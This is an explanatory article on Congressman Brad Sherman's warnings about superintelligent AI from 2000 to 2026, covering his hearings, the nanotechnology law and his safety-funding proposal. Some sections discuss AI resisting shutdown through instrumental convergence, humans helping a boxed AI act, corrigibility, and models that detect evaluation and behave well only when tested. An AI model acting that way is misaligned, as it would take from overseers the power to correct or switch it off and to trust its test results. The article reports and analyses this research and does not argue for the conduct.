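# Brad Sherman's Warnings About Superintelligent AI, 2000–2026

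## The first warnings and the nanotechnology law, 2000–2003

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, has served in the U.S. House of Representatives since 1997. His district, now California's 32nd, includes part of the San Fernando Valley. In 2003 he sat on the House Science Committee, which was then writing legislation for a federal nanotechnology program. By 2008 he chaired the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that handles nonproliferation.

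Since 2000, Sherman has told Congress that engineers may create an intelligence greater than our own, and that humanity might not survive it. Today this is usually called superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sherman's own term, "engineered intelligence", also includes smarter-than-human minds that genetic engineers might create. In the early years, he seems to have worried more about genetic engineers than computer engineers.

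### Two speeches in 2000

On the evening of May 17, 2000, near the end of a House speech about trade with China, Sherman turned to a topic that he admitted had him stumped. His staff had advised him to avoid it because he would look weird. The passage fills less than a page of the Congressional Record (2000). Sherman reprinted it in the appendix to a hearing on human genetic modification, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). In *Issues of the Day*, Sherman (2023) still dated his first treatment of the subject to 2000.

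Sherman began with three dangers that already got attention, nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation, and asked the House to add a fourth. He turned first to genetic engineering, arguing that biological engineers might produce an animal well above a guide dog and somewhat below a person in intelligence. The country would then have to decide whether it had made a better dog or a slave race. He thought that within 20, 30 or 50 years they could also engineer an intelligence beyond that of any human who has ever lived.

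Sherman devoted three paragraphs, perhaps a seventh of the text, to computers. He repeated a friend's remark that the last decision of the human race may be whether its successors are carbon-based or silicon-based. He added that people might some day invent machines "considerably smarter than us", which might or might not accept humans as their peers or masters. Last, he described nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, as the field in which silicon chips and brain cells might fuse.

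This is thin as a warning about AI. Sherman's range of 20 to 50 years applied to biology; he gave no date for computers and did not explain why a smarter machine would turn against people. He argued that the ethical questions would take longer to settle than the science would take to arrive, so the thinking should start first. He made a correspondingly small request, saying that he planned to introduce a bill for a national commission on engineered intelligence.

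Sherman returned to the subject on June 6, in an hour of floor time that had become available only minutes before (Sherman, 2000, *Various Issues of the Day*). This time he cited Albert Einstein, who had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939. By 1945, that exotic science had become public policy. According to the Congressional Record (2000), Sherman wished that the scientists had come to the politicians 20 or 30 years before the weapons existed. He did not expect engineered intelligence that decade or perhaps the next, but he expected it within the lifetime of the younger people in the room. He again asked for a commission, remarking dryly that Washington creates one whenever it does not know what to do.

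Sherman came to use the Einstein comparison regularly in his speeches, but it has a weakness. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, so nobody could have given a specific warning in 1915 or 1925, and a commission then would have had very little to examine. Sherman was asking for advice on a technology whose workings nobody yet knew, which is harder to get than early notice of a known one. This may also explain why he could describe the problem in 2000 but offered no rule for it.

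In the same speech Sherman mentioned a book he had not had a chance to read, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil sat across from him at a hearing three years later.

### Why a nanotechnology bill

A separate bill on a subject that embarrassed Sherman's own staff was unlikely to pass. The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, H.R. 766, was a more promising vehicle. The Science Committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert of New York, and the California Democrat Michael Honda introduced it on February 13, 2003. The bill was bipartisan, and the Bush administration wanted the program it would establish. It defined nanotechnology as science and engineering aimed at making materials, devices and systems at the atomic and molecular level, which was broad enough to plausibly cover both computer chips and altered genes.

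The bill's original text, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Compilation of Markups* (2004), already required the program to ensure that "societal and ethical concerns will be addressed as the technology is ...". A member who wanted Congress to consider superhuman machines only had to add them to the list of concerns.

Others had already raised similar fears. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then introduced a wide readership to the idea of swarms of intelligent, self-replicating nanorobots. The background paper for the committee's hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology mentions both, adding that many experts considered Joy's fears science fiction. It also reports that the National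 Science Foundation had invited research proposals on nanotechnology's societal implications for fiscal year 2001, received few, and funded none.

### The hearing of April 9, 2003

Kurzweil was one of four witnesses, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The others were Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a center for biological and environmental nanotechnology at Rice University; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes the responsible development of molecular nanotechnology.

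Most of the session concerned toxic particles, genetically modified food and whether sociologists should have a say. Sherman had five minutes to speak and said he had hours of material. He told the witnesses that intelligence is the most explosive thing in the universe because it gave us nuclear fusion. He said the last time a higher intelligence appeared on Earth was when Cro-Magnon met Neanderthal, and that the next one might be humanity's offspring, its competitor or a bit of both. He also responded to colleagues who thought it foolish to control science. He said Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was then briefing members on Iraq, and that the war's stated purpose was to keep the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science.

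After his time ran out, Sherman asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. He told them to shout out a number of years long enough that no one would hold them to it.

Kurzweil said 26 years, which would be 2029. Colvin said 45 years, or 2048. Peterson said 25 to 30 years, or 2028 to 2033, and was surprised that the question had come up at all. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never", and asked why the public should pay to produce a race of post-humans.

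The transcript of this hearing does not support Sherman's later claim that the experts had reached a consensus on roughly 25 years. Two of the four gave estimates between 25 and 30 years, one gave nearly double Sherman's figure, and one declined to forecast. The two who agreed were the two whose careers rested on expecting radical technology soon, while the laboratory scientist gave the longest estimate.

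The way Sherman asked the question also makes the figure less reliable. Just before asking, he reminded the room that Kurzweil's published estimate was about 30 years. Kurzweil then answered first, so the others had heard two similar numbers before they gave their own. Sherman had also defined the new intelligence to include products of genetic engineering and of mixtures of chips and tissue, so the answers are not strictly forecasts about AI.

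Only Kurzweil supported his number with a detailed argument, which he based on trends in miniaturization in his written statement, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. According to his models, electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per dimension each decade, so most technology would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. He predicted that by then computers would have more computing capacity than the human brain, and scientists would be finishing reverse engineering the brain and copying its design into software.

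Kurzweil did not share Sherman's alarm. He told the committee that the outcome would be an enhanced human species rather than a successor, and noted that some people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains. Colvin sided with Kurzweil when Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice, asked her about it. She said such prospects were too distant to study with much accuracy and called technology forecasting "a dangerous game". Only Winner, among the four witnesses, plainly agreed with Sherman.

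### H.R. 766 in committee

The House Committee on Science amended the bill on May 1. Sherman had his name on four amendments, two of them with Bell, and three of the four passed. The committee's report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists them.

One amendment widened the ethics clause so that the societal and ethical concerns the program had to address included environmental concerns, human performance enhancement and "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence". The committee adopted it by voice vote. The trade journal Semiconductor Digest also named Sherman as the amendment's sponsor, in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*.

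A second amendment required the National Academy of Sciences to study, within six years, whether the country needed standards or guidelines for safe nanotechnology. The committee's text listed seven topics for the study. The first was self-replicating machines, and the last two were "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. A third amendment, offered with Bell, required the program to report each year what it spent on societal and ethical research.

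The fourth would have provided money for the rest. Sherman and Bell asked the committee to reserve at least 5 percent of the program's appropriations for research on societal and ethical implications, the same share that the Human Genome Project had set aside for this purpose. The committee's bill included about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been about $118 million. Sherman argued that without a guaranteed minimum, physical scientists would run the program and the social questions would end up as a footnote in their reports. He asked whether it would have been wise to think about a nonproliferation treaty before building the bomb. Twenty years later, he would ask for 10 percent of AI research money to go to safety.

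According to Bell's figures, the government's nanotechnology initiative set itself a target of over 5 percent of the budget for this kind of work in fiscal year 2001 but, by the committee's best estimate, spent less than half of what it budgeted. The target then fell to 2.4 percent, and later to 2.2 percent.

The House Committee on Science transcript records several objections. Boehlert agreed that the research was needed but opposed putting a number in statute, and he feared that separate funding would keep the ethics research apart from the laboratory work it was supposed to influence. Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, said that social research needs little equipment and should cost far less than 5 percent. Phil Gingrey, a physician from Georgia, thought that genome research raised graver ethical questions than nanotechnology did. Sherman answered that a molecule built to attach to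 human genes and change them would belong to both fields.

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, disliked the idea. He said members of Congress were elected to make ethical judgments and did not need "panels of pontificators" to make them first. He asked whether Sherman would take money from a possible cancer cure to pay for philosophizing. Sherman replied that examining where the species was heading seemed a good investment, given everything else the federal government pays for.

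The amendment probably failed because of an objection from Brian Baird of Washington, a social scientist and a member of Sherman's own party. Baird doubted that spending 2, 5 or 7 percent would show that anyone had done the job, and said he would rather have regular reports. Boehlert immediately took up his point. Sherman and Bell had already offered to accept a lower figure, but nobody proposed one, and the committee rejected the amendment by voice vote.

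Ehlers's objection about cost was reasonable, since five percent meant more than $35 million in the first year for a field that had so far attracted only a handful of proposals. But Bell's figures, which showed what had happened to a voluntary target within two years, were the best evidence anyone produced that morning, and no opponent disputed them. The committee declined to copy the fixed share used for the genome project's program, but its report still compared the new ethics research with that program.

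Sherman called the vote shortsighted. He also explained, in an interview for The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), why computers were not yet his chief worry. He said nobody knew whether engineers could make a computer "self-aware and ambitious", and that a computer would not be so until it demanded the minimum wage. Genetic engineers, by contrast, start with living material that already has both qualities. Sherman uses "ambition" to mean an instinct to survive joined to a desire to change the world in order to survive, and often to multiply. This idea, which was missing from his 2000 speech, gives a reason why greater intelligence might be dangerous, and it led him to see the carbon-based successor as the nearer threat.

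### From the House amendment to the law

The full House passed H.R. 766 later that month by 405 votes to 19, according to wtfvote.us' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. But the bill that became law was the U.S. Senate's *S. 189* (2003), which the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced in January and the Commerce Committee rewrote in September. The Senate passed it on November 18 and the House on November 20, according to the legislative history of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). President George W. Bush signed it on December 3 as Public Law 108-153.

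The law requires the program to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns are considered as nanotechnology develops. These include the use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

The enacted phrase is narrower than "nonhuman intelligence" in Sherman's amendment, which could include an intelligent animal or a basic chess program. It refers almost exclusively to superintelligence and leaves out the engineered animals that had taken up so much of the 2000 speeches. The law also requires only that the concerns be considered, whereas the House text had required the program to address them.

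Sherman's part in bringing machine intelligence into the nanotechnology law is well documented, but it is at best a reasonable guess that he wrote the law's phrase "exceeds human capacity". H.R. 766 did not mention artificial or nonhuman intelligence when Boehlert and Honda introduced it. Sherman's amendments added both to the House bill, and the enacted clause keeps the same pairing of human enhancement and machine intelligence. The final phrase is also close to the May report of the House Committee on Science, which had asked for work on technologies that might create entities "with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". But the report does not attribute that passage to any member, the law grew out of the Senate's bill, and it is unclear who chose the final wording.

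The law required little in practice. It set up a research program on societal concerns and required the federally funded nanotechnology centers to include such work, but it set no 5 percent floor. It did not make the AI question a separate task for any agency or set aside money for it. When the National Institutes of Health summarized the act that December, it described the ethics program in one sentence and did not mention AI.

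Sherman's study survived in altered form. The law required the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to conduct a one-time assessment of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for the responsible development of nanotechnology. The list of topics again ended with artificial intelligence. In 2006 the council published the review meant to contain this assessment, *A Matter of Size*. Its chapter on responsible development deals mainly with whether nanomaterials harm health and the environment, the worry Colvin had pressed on the committee three years earlier. The review led to no federal standard or guideline on superintelligence.

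## The "engineered intelligence" speech and the 2008 hearing, 2005–2019

In June 2005 Sherman gave the commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he had studied. He told the graduates that computer engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than any human. The wording comes from his 2026 speech to another UCLA class, in which he quoted the earlier address. His office reprinted the 2026 speech in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

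Three decades from 2005 is about 2035, seven years later than the 2028 that Sherman usually took from the 2003 hearing. The 2005 forecast is also bolder in one respect, because it gives a rough date for a self-aware computer, and two years earlier he had told The Hill that nobody knew whether engineers could make one.

Around the same time, Sherman raised the subject at a House Science Committee meeting on bills to train more scientists. He offered no amendment, but said he hoped some of the new researchers would work on making sure that very intelligent computers "avoid self-awareness ... and ambition". In 2000 and 2003 he had mostly wanted commissions, studies and money for ethics research, but now he was asking for engineering. The trade publication Inside Higher Ed reported the remark, and the political gossip site Wonkette mocked it. Wonkette's *Brad Sherman* advised him to get robots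 elected to the House if he wanted them to lack self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, and called the committee the goofiest in Congress.

### One speech, several versions

Sherman set out his whole argument in a keynote to a healthcare technology conference on December 10, 2007, titled "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species". He kept revising the text afterward, so any particular sentence may not be what the audience heard. The web version, *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), is dated February 5, 2007, ten months before the conference, and is marked as updated in October 2013. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed a different version in June 2008, which cites an article from that spring. In May 2019 Sherman submitted the 2013 text, almost unchanged, to the House Science Committee.

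Most of the changes concern biology. In the 2008 printing, Sherman expected genetic engineers to be able to build a mammal with a 300-pound brain in "roughly 30 or 40 years", and thought that within the same period "our children" might hardly resemble us. By 2013 he had removed both dates and changed the children to grandchildren. In 2019 he weakened "should be able" to "may be able". He also cut two lines about himself from the 2008 version. In one, he said people had urged him not to make the issue the centerpiece of his reelection campaign. The other was the joke about electing computers to Congress, which he credited to a journalist.

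*Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2019) still reported a consensus of experts that "in roughly 25 years" a computer would pass the Turing test and exceed human intelligence. A computer passes this test if a person exchanging text with it cannot tell it from a human. The 25 years ran from the April 2003 hearing and so ended in 2028, but a reader in 2019 could easily have taken them to end in 2044. At that hearing, Sherman had asked witnesses about an intelligence greater than any known human's, a harder standard than passing for a person in conversation.

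In every version of the speech, Sherman took comfort from having "far more than six years" to prepare, unless people chose to squander "the next few decades". Six years was the time between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the first atomic bombs. This reassurance was weaker by 2019, when his own forecast left only nine years.

### The argument

Sherman starts from the premise that the most intelligent species dominates the others. He again used the Neanderthals as his example, saying that their meeting with our ancestors roughly 50,000 years ago "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals".

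He then argued that computers would keep improving because people would use intelligent computers to design more intelligent ones, which he called "a positive feedback loop". The British mathematician I. J. Good had made this argument in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Sherman did not say how fast his loop would run. Elsewhere in the speech he predicted that the new technologies would arrive gradually. That is hard to reconcile with the feedback loop, because a loop that speeds up would take away the years he was counting on for reflection.

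Some people told Sherman not to worry, because even a malevolent computer is stuck in a box and cannot touch anything. He answered that there are humans who would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip". His view that people would help a computer act in the world has held up well, though they needed less temptation than he expected. In the 2020s AI companies connected their models to the internet, email and other people's computers as ordinary product features.

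Sherman took comfort mainly in the difference between intelligence and ambition, by which he meant a drive to survive. His washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He thought a computer might be extremely intelligent, or even self-aware, and still not care about being turned off.

He had argued in 2003 that living things are different, and he now added that this is because evolution selected them for wanting to live. Microbes that did not seek to survive or replicate, he said, failed to do so. This is why the mammal with the giant brain, which he imagined beating his listeners' grandchildren on the law school entrance test, worried him at least as much as a computer did. The mammal was also the least plausible part of the speech, since the largest brain of any known animal, the sperm whale's, weighs less than 20 pounds.

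Sherman said he had urged DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to develop computers as useful as possible "while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition". He did not say when he had asked or mention a reply. The request was part of his larger plan for society to take the benefits of supercomputers and genetics first, without creating new levels of intelligence. Society could then pause and decide whether it wanted "a new intelligent species or two".

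### What the Neanderthals can show

The Neanderthal comparison shows that a species of capable, tool-using humans can disappear after another kind of human moves in. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence was the cause. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and anthropologists still disagree about why. Their brains were about as large as ours. They lived in small, inbred groups, and most people outside Africa carry about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, so some were absorbed rather than destroyed. In 2017 the biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman simulated the replacement and found that steady migration from Africa could have caused it even if neither population had an advantage.

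Sherman's own distinction also limits the comparison. Neanderthals and modern humans both evolved, wanted to live, and hunted many of the same animals. At best, their meeting shows what can happen when a more intelligent rival is also ambitious. We cannot learn from it whether a computer would be ambitious, which is the main point in dispute about AI.

### Does ambition need an instinct?

Sherman's claim that intelligence need not bring ambition resembles an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He did not find this comforting, because he also argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

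The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it can foresee a shutdown and prevent it, doing so helps it win. It would have this reason to resist even without an evolutionary past, a fear of death or any other feeling.

On this view, the washing machine is a poor guide to how more advanced machines would behave. It does not resist being unplugged, because it cannot predict the unplugging and has no plan that unplugging would disrupt. A much more capable machine with a long job to finish might have both such a plan and the ability to predict being unplugged.

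The thesis also makes the DARPA request harder to meet than Sherman supposed, since he spoke as if engineers could leave ambition out. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a machine given a task will develop something that works like ambition, and one that is very good at getting around obstacles may treat its own off switch as an obstacle. Sherman's other target, self-awareness, was better chosen than it sounds. If he meant only a machine's knowledge that it exists in a world it can affect, a robot needs some self-awareness to foresee its own shutdown.

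Critics reply that the thesis is too strong. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to show that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean toward leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping its later options open. He found no comparable general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. This is a useful correction, though an agent that wants to keep its options open will often need to stay switched on.

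Developers also do not choose goals at random. A system that answers one question and stops has little to gain from survival, so the useful, unambitious computer that Sherman wanted is possible in principle. But a system that can run a long project unattended is worth more money, and instrumental convergence applies more strongly to it. Sherman was right that ambition does not follow from intelligence alone, but he was probably wrong to think that a machine could acquire it only through something like a survival instinct. Researchers have since begun to test this directly by observing how AI models behave when faced with shutdown.

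### The hearing of June 19, 2008

By 2008 Sherman had left the Science Committee and thought he had lost his chance to discuss the subject at hearings. He now chaired the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on nonproliferation and was waiting for a foreign policy scholar to make the subject relevant to his new job. Jamie Metzl, executive vice president of the Asia Society, did so with the article "Brave New World War" in the journal Democracy. The journal announced that the article had "compelled" the subcommittee to hold a hearing (Democracy, 2008).

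Metzl, who was writing about genetics, expected some countries to start genetically enhancing their people. Other countries would then fall behind, join in, try to stop them by force or agree on rules. He based his proposed rules on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and promises the others help with civilian nuclear power if they forgo such weapons. Under Metzl's version, countries ahead in genetics would share basic science with those that accepted common limits. A panel of experts and ethicists would report every year on each country's research, and countries that tolerated violations could lose some of the benefits. Metzl thought it was too early to draft such a treaty and asked for a commission on genetics and national security.

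The other witnesses differed mainly over how much agreement already existed. Richard Hayes, head of the Center for Genetics and Society, was the most hopeful. His group's survey of laws in 192 countries found that among the 30 OECD members, mostly rich countries, 97 percent had banned reproductive cloning and 83 percent had banned inheritable genetic modification. He wanted a high-level task force to compare several kinds of treaty. Nigel Cameron, a bioethicist, doubted that the ban on inheritable changes would last once parents could use them to prevent serious disease. He preferred to build on existing human rights declarations. Paul Billings, a physician who ran a diagnostics company, also opposed inheritable modification, but wanted international law only after broad study had shown a need for it. He told Sherman that another country's new gun was probably a bigger direct threat to American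 lives. Ed Royce of California, the subcommittee's senior Republican, warned that a consensus on genes would be harder to reach than the nuclear one, which was already weakening.

Royce also pointed to a loophole in the model, since some countries had gone as far as the nuclear treaty allowed and then withdrawn from it. Later in the hearing, Sherman said that on one reading of the treaty, a member may make its own reactor fuel, which can bring it within months of a bomb without breaking the rules. He said nobody guards the gold at Fort Knox by letting people come within eight inches of it and trusting the law to stop them from grabbing a bar. He asked how a treaty on biology could keep countries well short of what it prohibits.

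Metzl had no real answer. He said a treaty should restrict applications rather than research, because "knowledge finds a way". Sherman said this scared him a little. He also saw that the nuclear treaty works partly by treating countries unequally, since a few can hold dangerous technology on behalf of the rest. If the same rules applied to all, humanity might have to give up any technology it could not trust every country with.

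These problems also apply to AI, where helpful and dangerous systems use much the same chips and methods. Metzl said of nuclear weapons, "Either you have them or you do not." Superintelligence has no such obvious threshold, and a country might not know it had crossed one. But large data centers are easier to find than a genetics laboratory, so inspectors would have somewhere to start. Sherman still recommended the nuclear treaty as a possible model in 2026.

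AI hardly came up at the 2008 hearing. Sherman listed "super-computers" among the things science might create, but said they were just outside the hearing's scope. His prepared statement included the feedback loop and the Neanderthals, and he put the keynote into the record. Cameron, in *Prepared Witness Testimony*, mentioned machine intelligence that "supplants corporeal Homo sapiens altogether", but only as one of the futures that technology enthusiasts had in mind. During the questioning, members and witnesses discussed embryos, cloned sheep and bomb-sniffing dogs, and nobody proposed a limit on computers. Sherman did propose a limit on biology, a ban on raising an animal's intelligence above its natural level or a person's above the human average. He also told the witnesses that humans would most likely not be the dominant species by the end of the century.

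Press coverage was sparse but fairly respectful. Andrew Leonard, in Salon's *A human-animal hybrid nonproliferation treaty?* (2008), called the subject one of the great stories of the century, though he admitted that his eyes had started to roll at talk of eternal life and an end to scarcity. He thought the treaty had little chance because research that the United States banned would move elsewhere, and he wished the politicians "Good luck". A report on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, Hayes's organization, listed supercomputers among the possible results of genetic research.

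No treaty of the kind Metzl described followed. Ten years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

### Back on the Science Committee, 2019

Sherman later returned to the Science Committee, and on June 26, 2019 it held a hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by the social science association COSSA, lists the witnesses as Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Much of the discussion was about biased software and its effects on workers.

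Sherman delivered a short version of his speech, now placing the meeting with the Neanderthals 200,000 years ago, earlier than he had before. He then asked what percentage of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition. None of the witnesses gave a figure. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Clark answered a somewhat different question. He said that OpenAI had a safety team and that much of the team's work dealt with computers that achieve the objective people set for them in an "incredibly harmful" way. One remedy, he said, was to have the systems learn human values.

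"Learning values is nice," Sherman replied, and asked again about self-awareness and ambition. When Clark returned to values, Sherman said he did not want "to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence". He wanted a tool that does not seek to affect the world.

Sherman and Clark had a real disagreement, but Sherman moved on too quickly to learn much from it. Clark was describing a machine that could do great harm without ambition, by pursuing a badly chosen objective, and Sherman's theory did not cover that case. Clark's remedy did not answer Sherman's objection either, because Sherman wanted humans to stay in charge, and a machine with excellent values might still end up in charge instead.

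Sherman then told the witnesses that top experts had predicted in 2003 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2028, and asked whether anyone had a different estimate. Whittaker had none and questioned whether the test was valid. Sherman said he didn't see anybody offering another number, "so I guess we have that one". The lack of another estimate from the four witnesses does little to support the date, since most of them had come to talk about other problems.

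Sherman made a stronger argument at the end of his time. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had also raised the prospect of a new level of intelligence, and Sherman thought others had dismissed it too easily on the grounds that computers could not yet drive a car without hitting a child. He agreed that cars should not hit children, but said this was no reason to ignore the longer-term danger, because "we are the Neanderthal creating our own Cro-Magnon".

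## The 2023 House speech and the proposal to spend a tenth of AI research money on safety

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sherman repeated his question about self-awareness and ambition at a House Science subcommittee hearing. He asked whether anyone was working on a "governor" that would let people have very useful computers without general intelligence, self-awareness or ambition. Elham Tabassi of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, said she knew of no such research at her agency or elsewhere. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Charles Isbell, a dean at Georgia Tech, said he knew of no large effort to stop computers from reaching general intelligence, partly because nobody yet knew how to build it. He said researchers thought in simpler terms of preventing harm, rather than in terms of self-awareness or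 ambition.

A small field did exist. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues studied how to build a machine that would let people correct it or shut it down, but they did not find a satisfactory design. Still, if a NIST official and a computing dean could not name any such work, Sherman had good reason to think there was very little of it.

### The speech of April 28, 2023

By the following spring, many more people were worried about AI. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On April 26, Speaker Kevin McCarthy gathered House members to hear MIT professors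 Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry explain the technology. Two days later, Sherman thanked McCarthy for the briefing, remarking that he did not often commend him, and gave his own speech.

He set aside privacy violations and wrongly denied loans, because earlier technologies had caused them too. He focused on the second half of the century, when AI might know that it exists, have a will of its own and want to survive. For now, he said, AI was a tool, like writing, fire or jet travel, and the largest computer would help you work out a price if you told it you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts.

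This example has the same gap as his washing machine. Nobody had given that computer a long job that unplugging would interrupt.

### Why he dismissed the pause

Sherman predicted that the six-month pause would not happen, because China would not stop and American companies saw big profits. The leading developers did not pause, and Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter came out.

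Sherman also said that a pause "wouldn't accomplish much", since the issues were intractable and the country had already wasted 23 years. This argument is weaker, because for most of those years there was no system to study. Researchers with access to GPT-4 could probably have learned more in six months than a commission could have in 2000. The letter proposing the pause was also closer to Sherman's position than he acknowledged. It warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", the same danger he described as a successor species, and it called for public funding of technical safety research.

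His reasons count mainly against a voluntary pause. If an agreement bound both China and the American companies, and each side could check on the other, neither would have to fear falling behind. Sherman held a hearing in 2008 on that kind of agreement for genetics, but he did not suggest one for AI in 2023.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, moved in this direction by signing a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, the statement asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers did not promise to use those tools. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a web page from Rep. Sherman's office about his 2026 bill, still describes any future pause as unlikely.

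### A tenth of the money

Sherman proposed that 10 percent of "all the money we spend on AI research" go to monitoring for and preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition, rather than proposing a pause. He expected the private sector to work on making AI profitable rather than trustworthy. In 2003 he had asked for half that share of a nanotechnology budget, 5 percent, for the broader purpose of ethics research.

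He added that researchers should perhaps also watch for an AI's awareness that people are monitoring it. This may be the most useful idea in the speech, though he gave it only one sentence. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests, in which case good results would prove little. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

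The size of the proposal depends almost entirely on whom Sherman meant by "we". If he meant the federal government, the sum was about $180 million. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) put federal AI research outside defense at about $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2023. If he meant everyone, the sum was far larger, since Sherman's office says society is spending "trillions of dollars" to make AI more powerful, and a tenth of even one trillion is $100 billion.

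The larger figure is a rough illustration. The office gives no source or time period for the trillions it cites, which presumably include data centers and chips that companies use to serve customers as well as to do research. Still, on the same page the office asks the country to start by spending "a few million". If that means $5 million, it is one twenty-thousandth of $100 billion.

Sherman did not say who would enforce the rule. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants fairly easily, but making private companies spend a tenth of their AI research budgets on safety would require a mandate or a tax, and somebody would have to audit the spending.

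The auditor would need to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult because the same work can serve other purposes. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Research into what happens inside a model may expose a hidden goal, or may only help engineers build a stronger model. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel work they already do as safety research. Brian Baird raised much the same doubt about the 5 percent floor in 2003.

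Sherman's three targets also need definitions. A chatbot can already say that it is a computer program talking to a person, so a loose definition of "self-aware" would have triggered a warning in 2023. A strict definition would require feelings, which nobody knows how to test for. Ambition is easier to test for, because researchers can observe whether a system resists shutdown or tries to copy itself.

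The best argument for a legal minimum is the poor record of voluntary ones. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. This was twice the share Sherman proposed, though of computing power rather than money. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. The nanotechnology program's voluntary target for ethics research had shrunk similarly twenty years earlier.

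Congress did not adopt the 10 percent rule. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on July 23, 2024, Sherman warned that when landlords use AI to screen tenants, people with an old conviction or eviction lose the chance to make their case face to face, according to MeriTalk's *Legislators Take Aim at AI-Fueled Bias in Housing*. This was one of the short-term problems he had set aside on the House floor.

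### Stricter limits for genes

Sherman still described a race between computer engineers and genetic engineers, but he now thought AI was ahead. He repeated his point that living things already want to survive, this time saying that the smallest insect objects to being "unplugged". He also reused his example of a giant mammal, but gave it a 100-pound brain instead of the 300-pound one in his earlier article.

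Sherman wanted outright bans on some uses of genetic engineering. Under his proposal, doctors could use it to prevent intellectual disability, but nobody could use it to create intelligence beyond that of the average human or to make an animal more intelligent than is normal for its species. He had proposed much the same in 2008. He also wanted to ban the creation of humans with impaired will or intelligence, because he thought a ruler like Kim Jong-un might try to breed submissive subjects.

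The line at the average human would be hard to apply. About half of all people are already above it, and nobody can measure an embryo's intelligence. A parent could also claim to be preventing a disability while seeking much more than that. Sherman himself expected this move from repairing humans to creating what he called the transhuman.

Sherman did not explain why he would ban engineering smarter people but only fund safety research for smarter computers. His argument that China would not stop applies to gene editing as well. He may have treated the two differently because he expected AI to remain a harmless tool for decades, whereas any engineered animal would have a survival instinct from the start.

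### ChatGPT, the parrot and the Turing test

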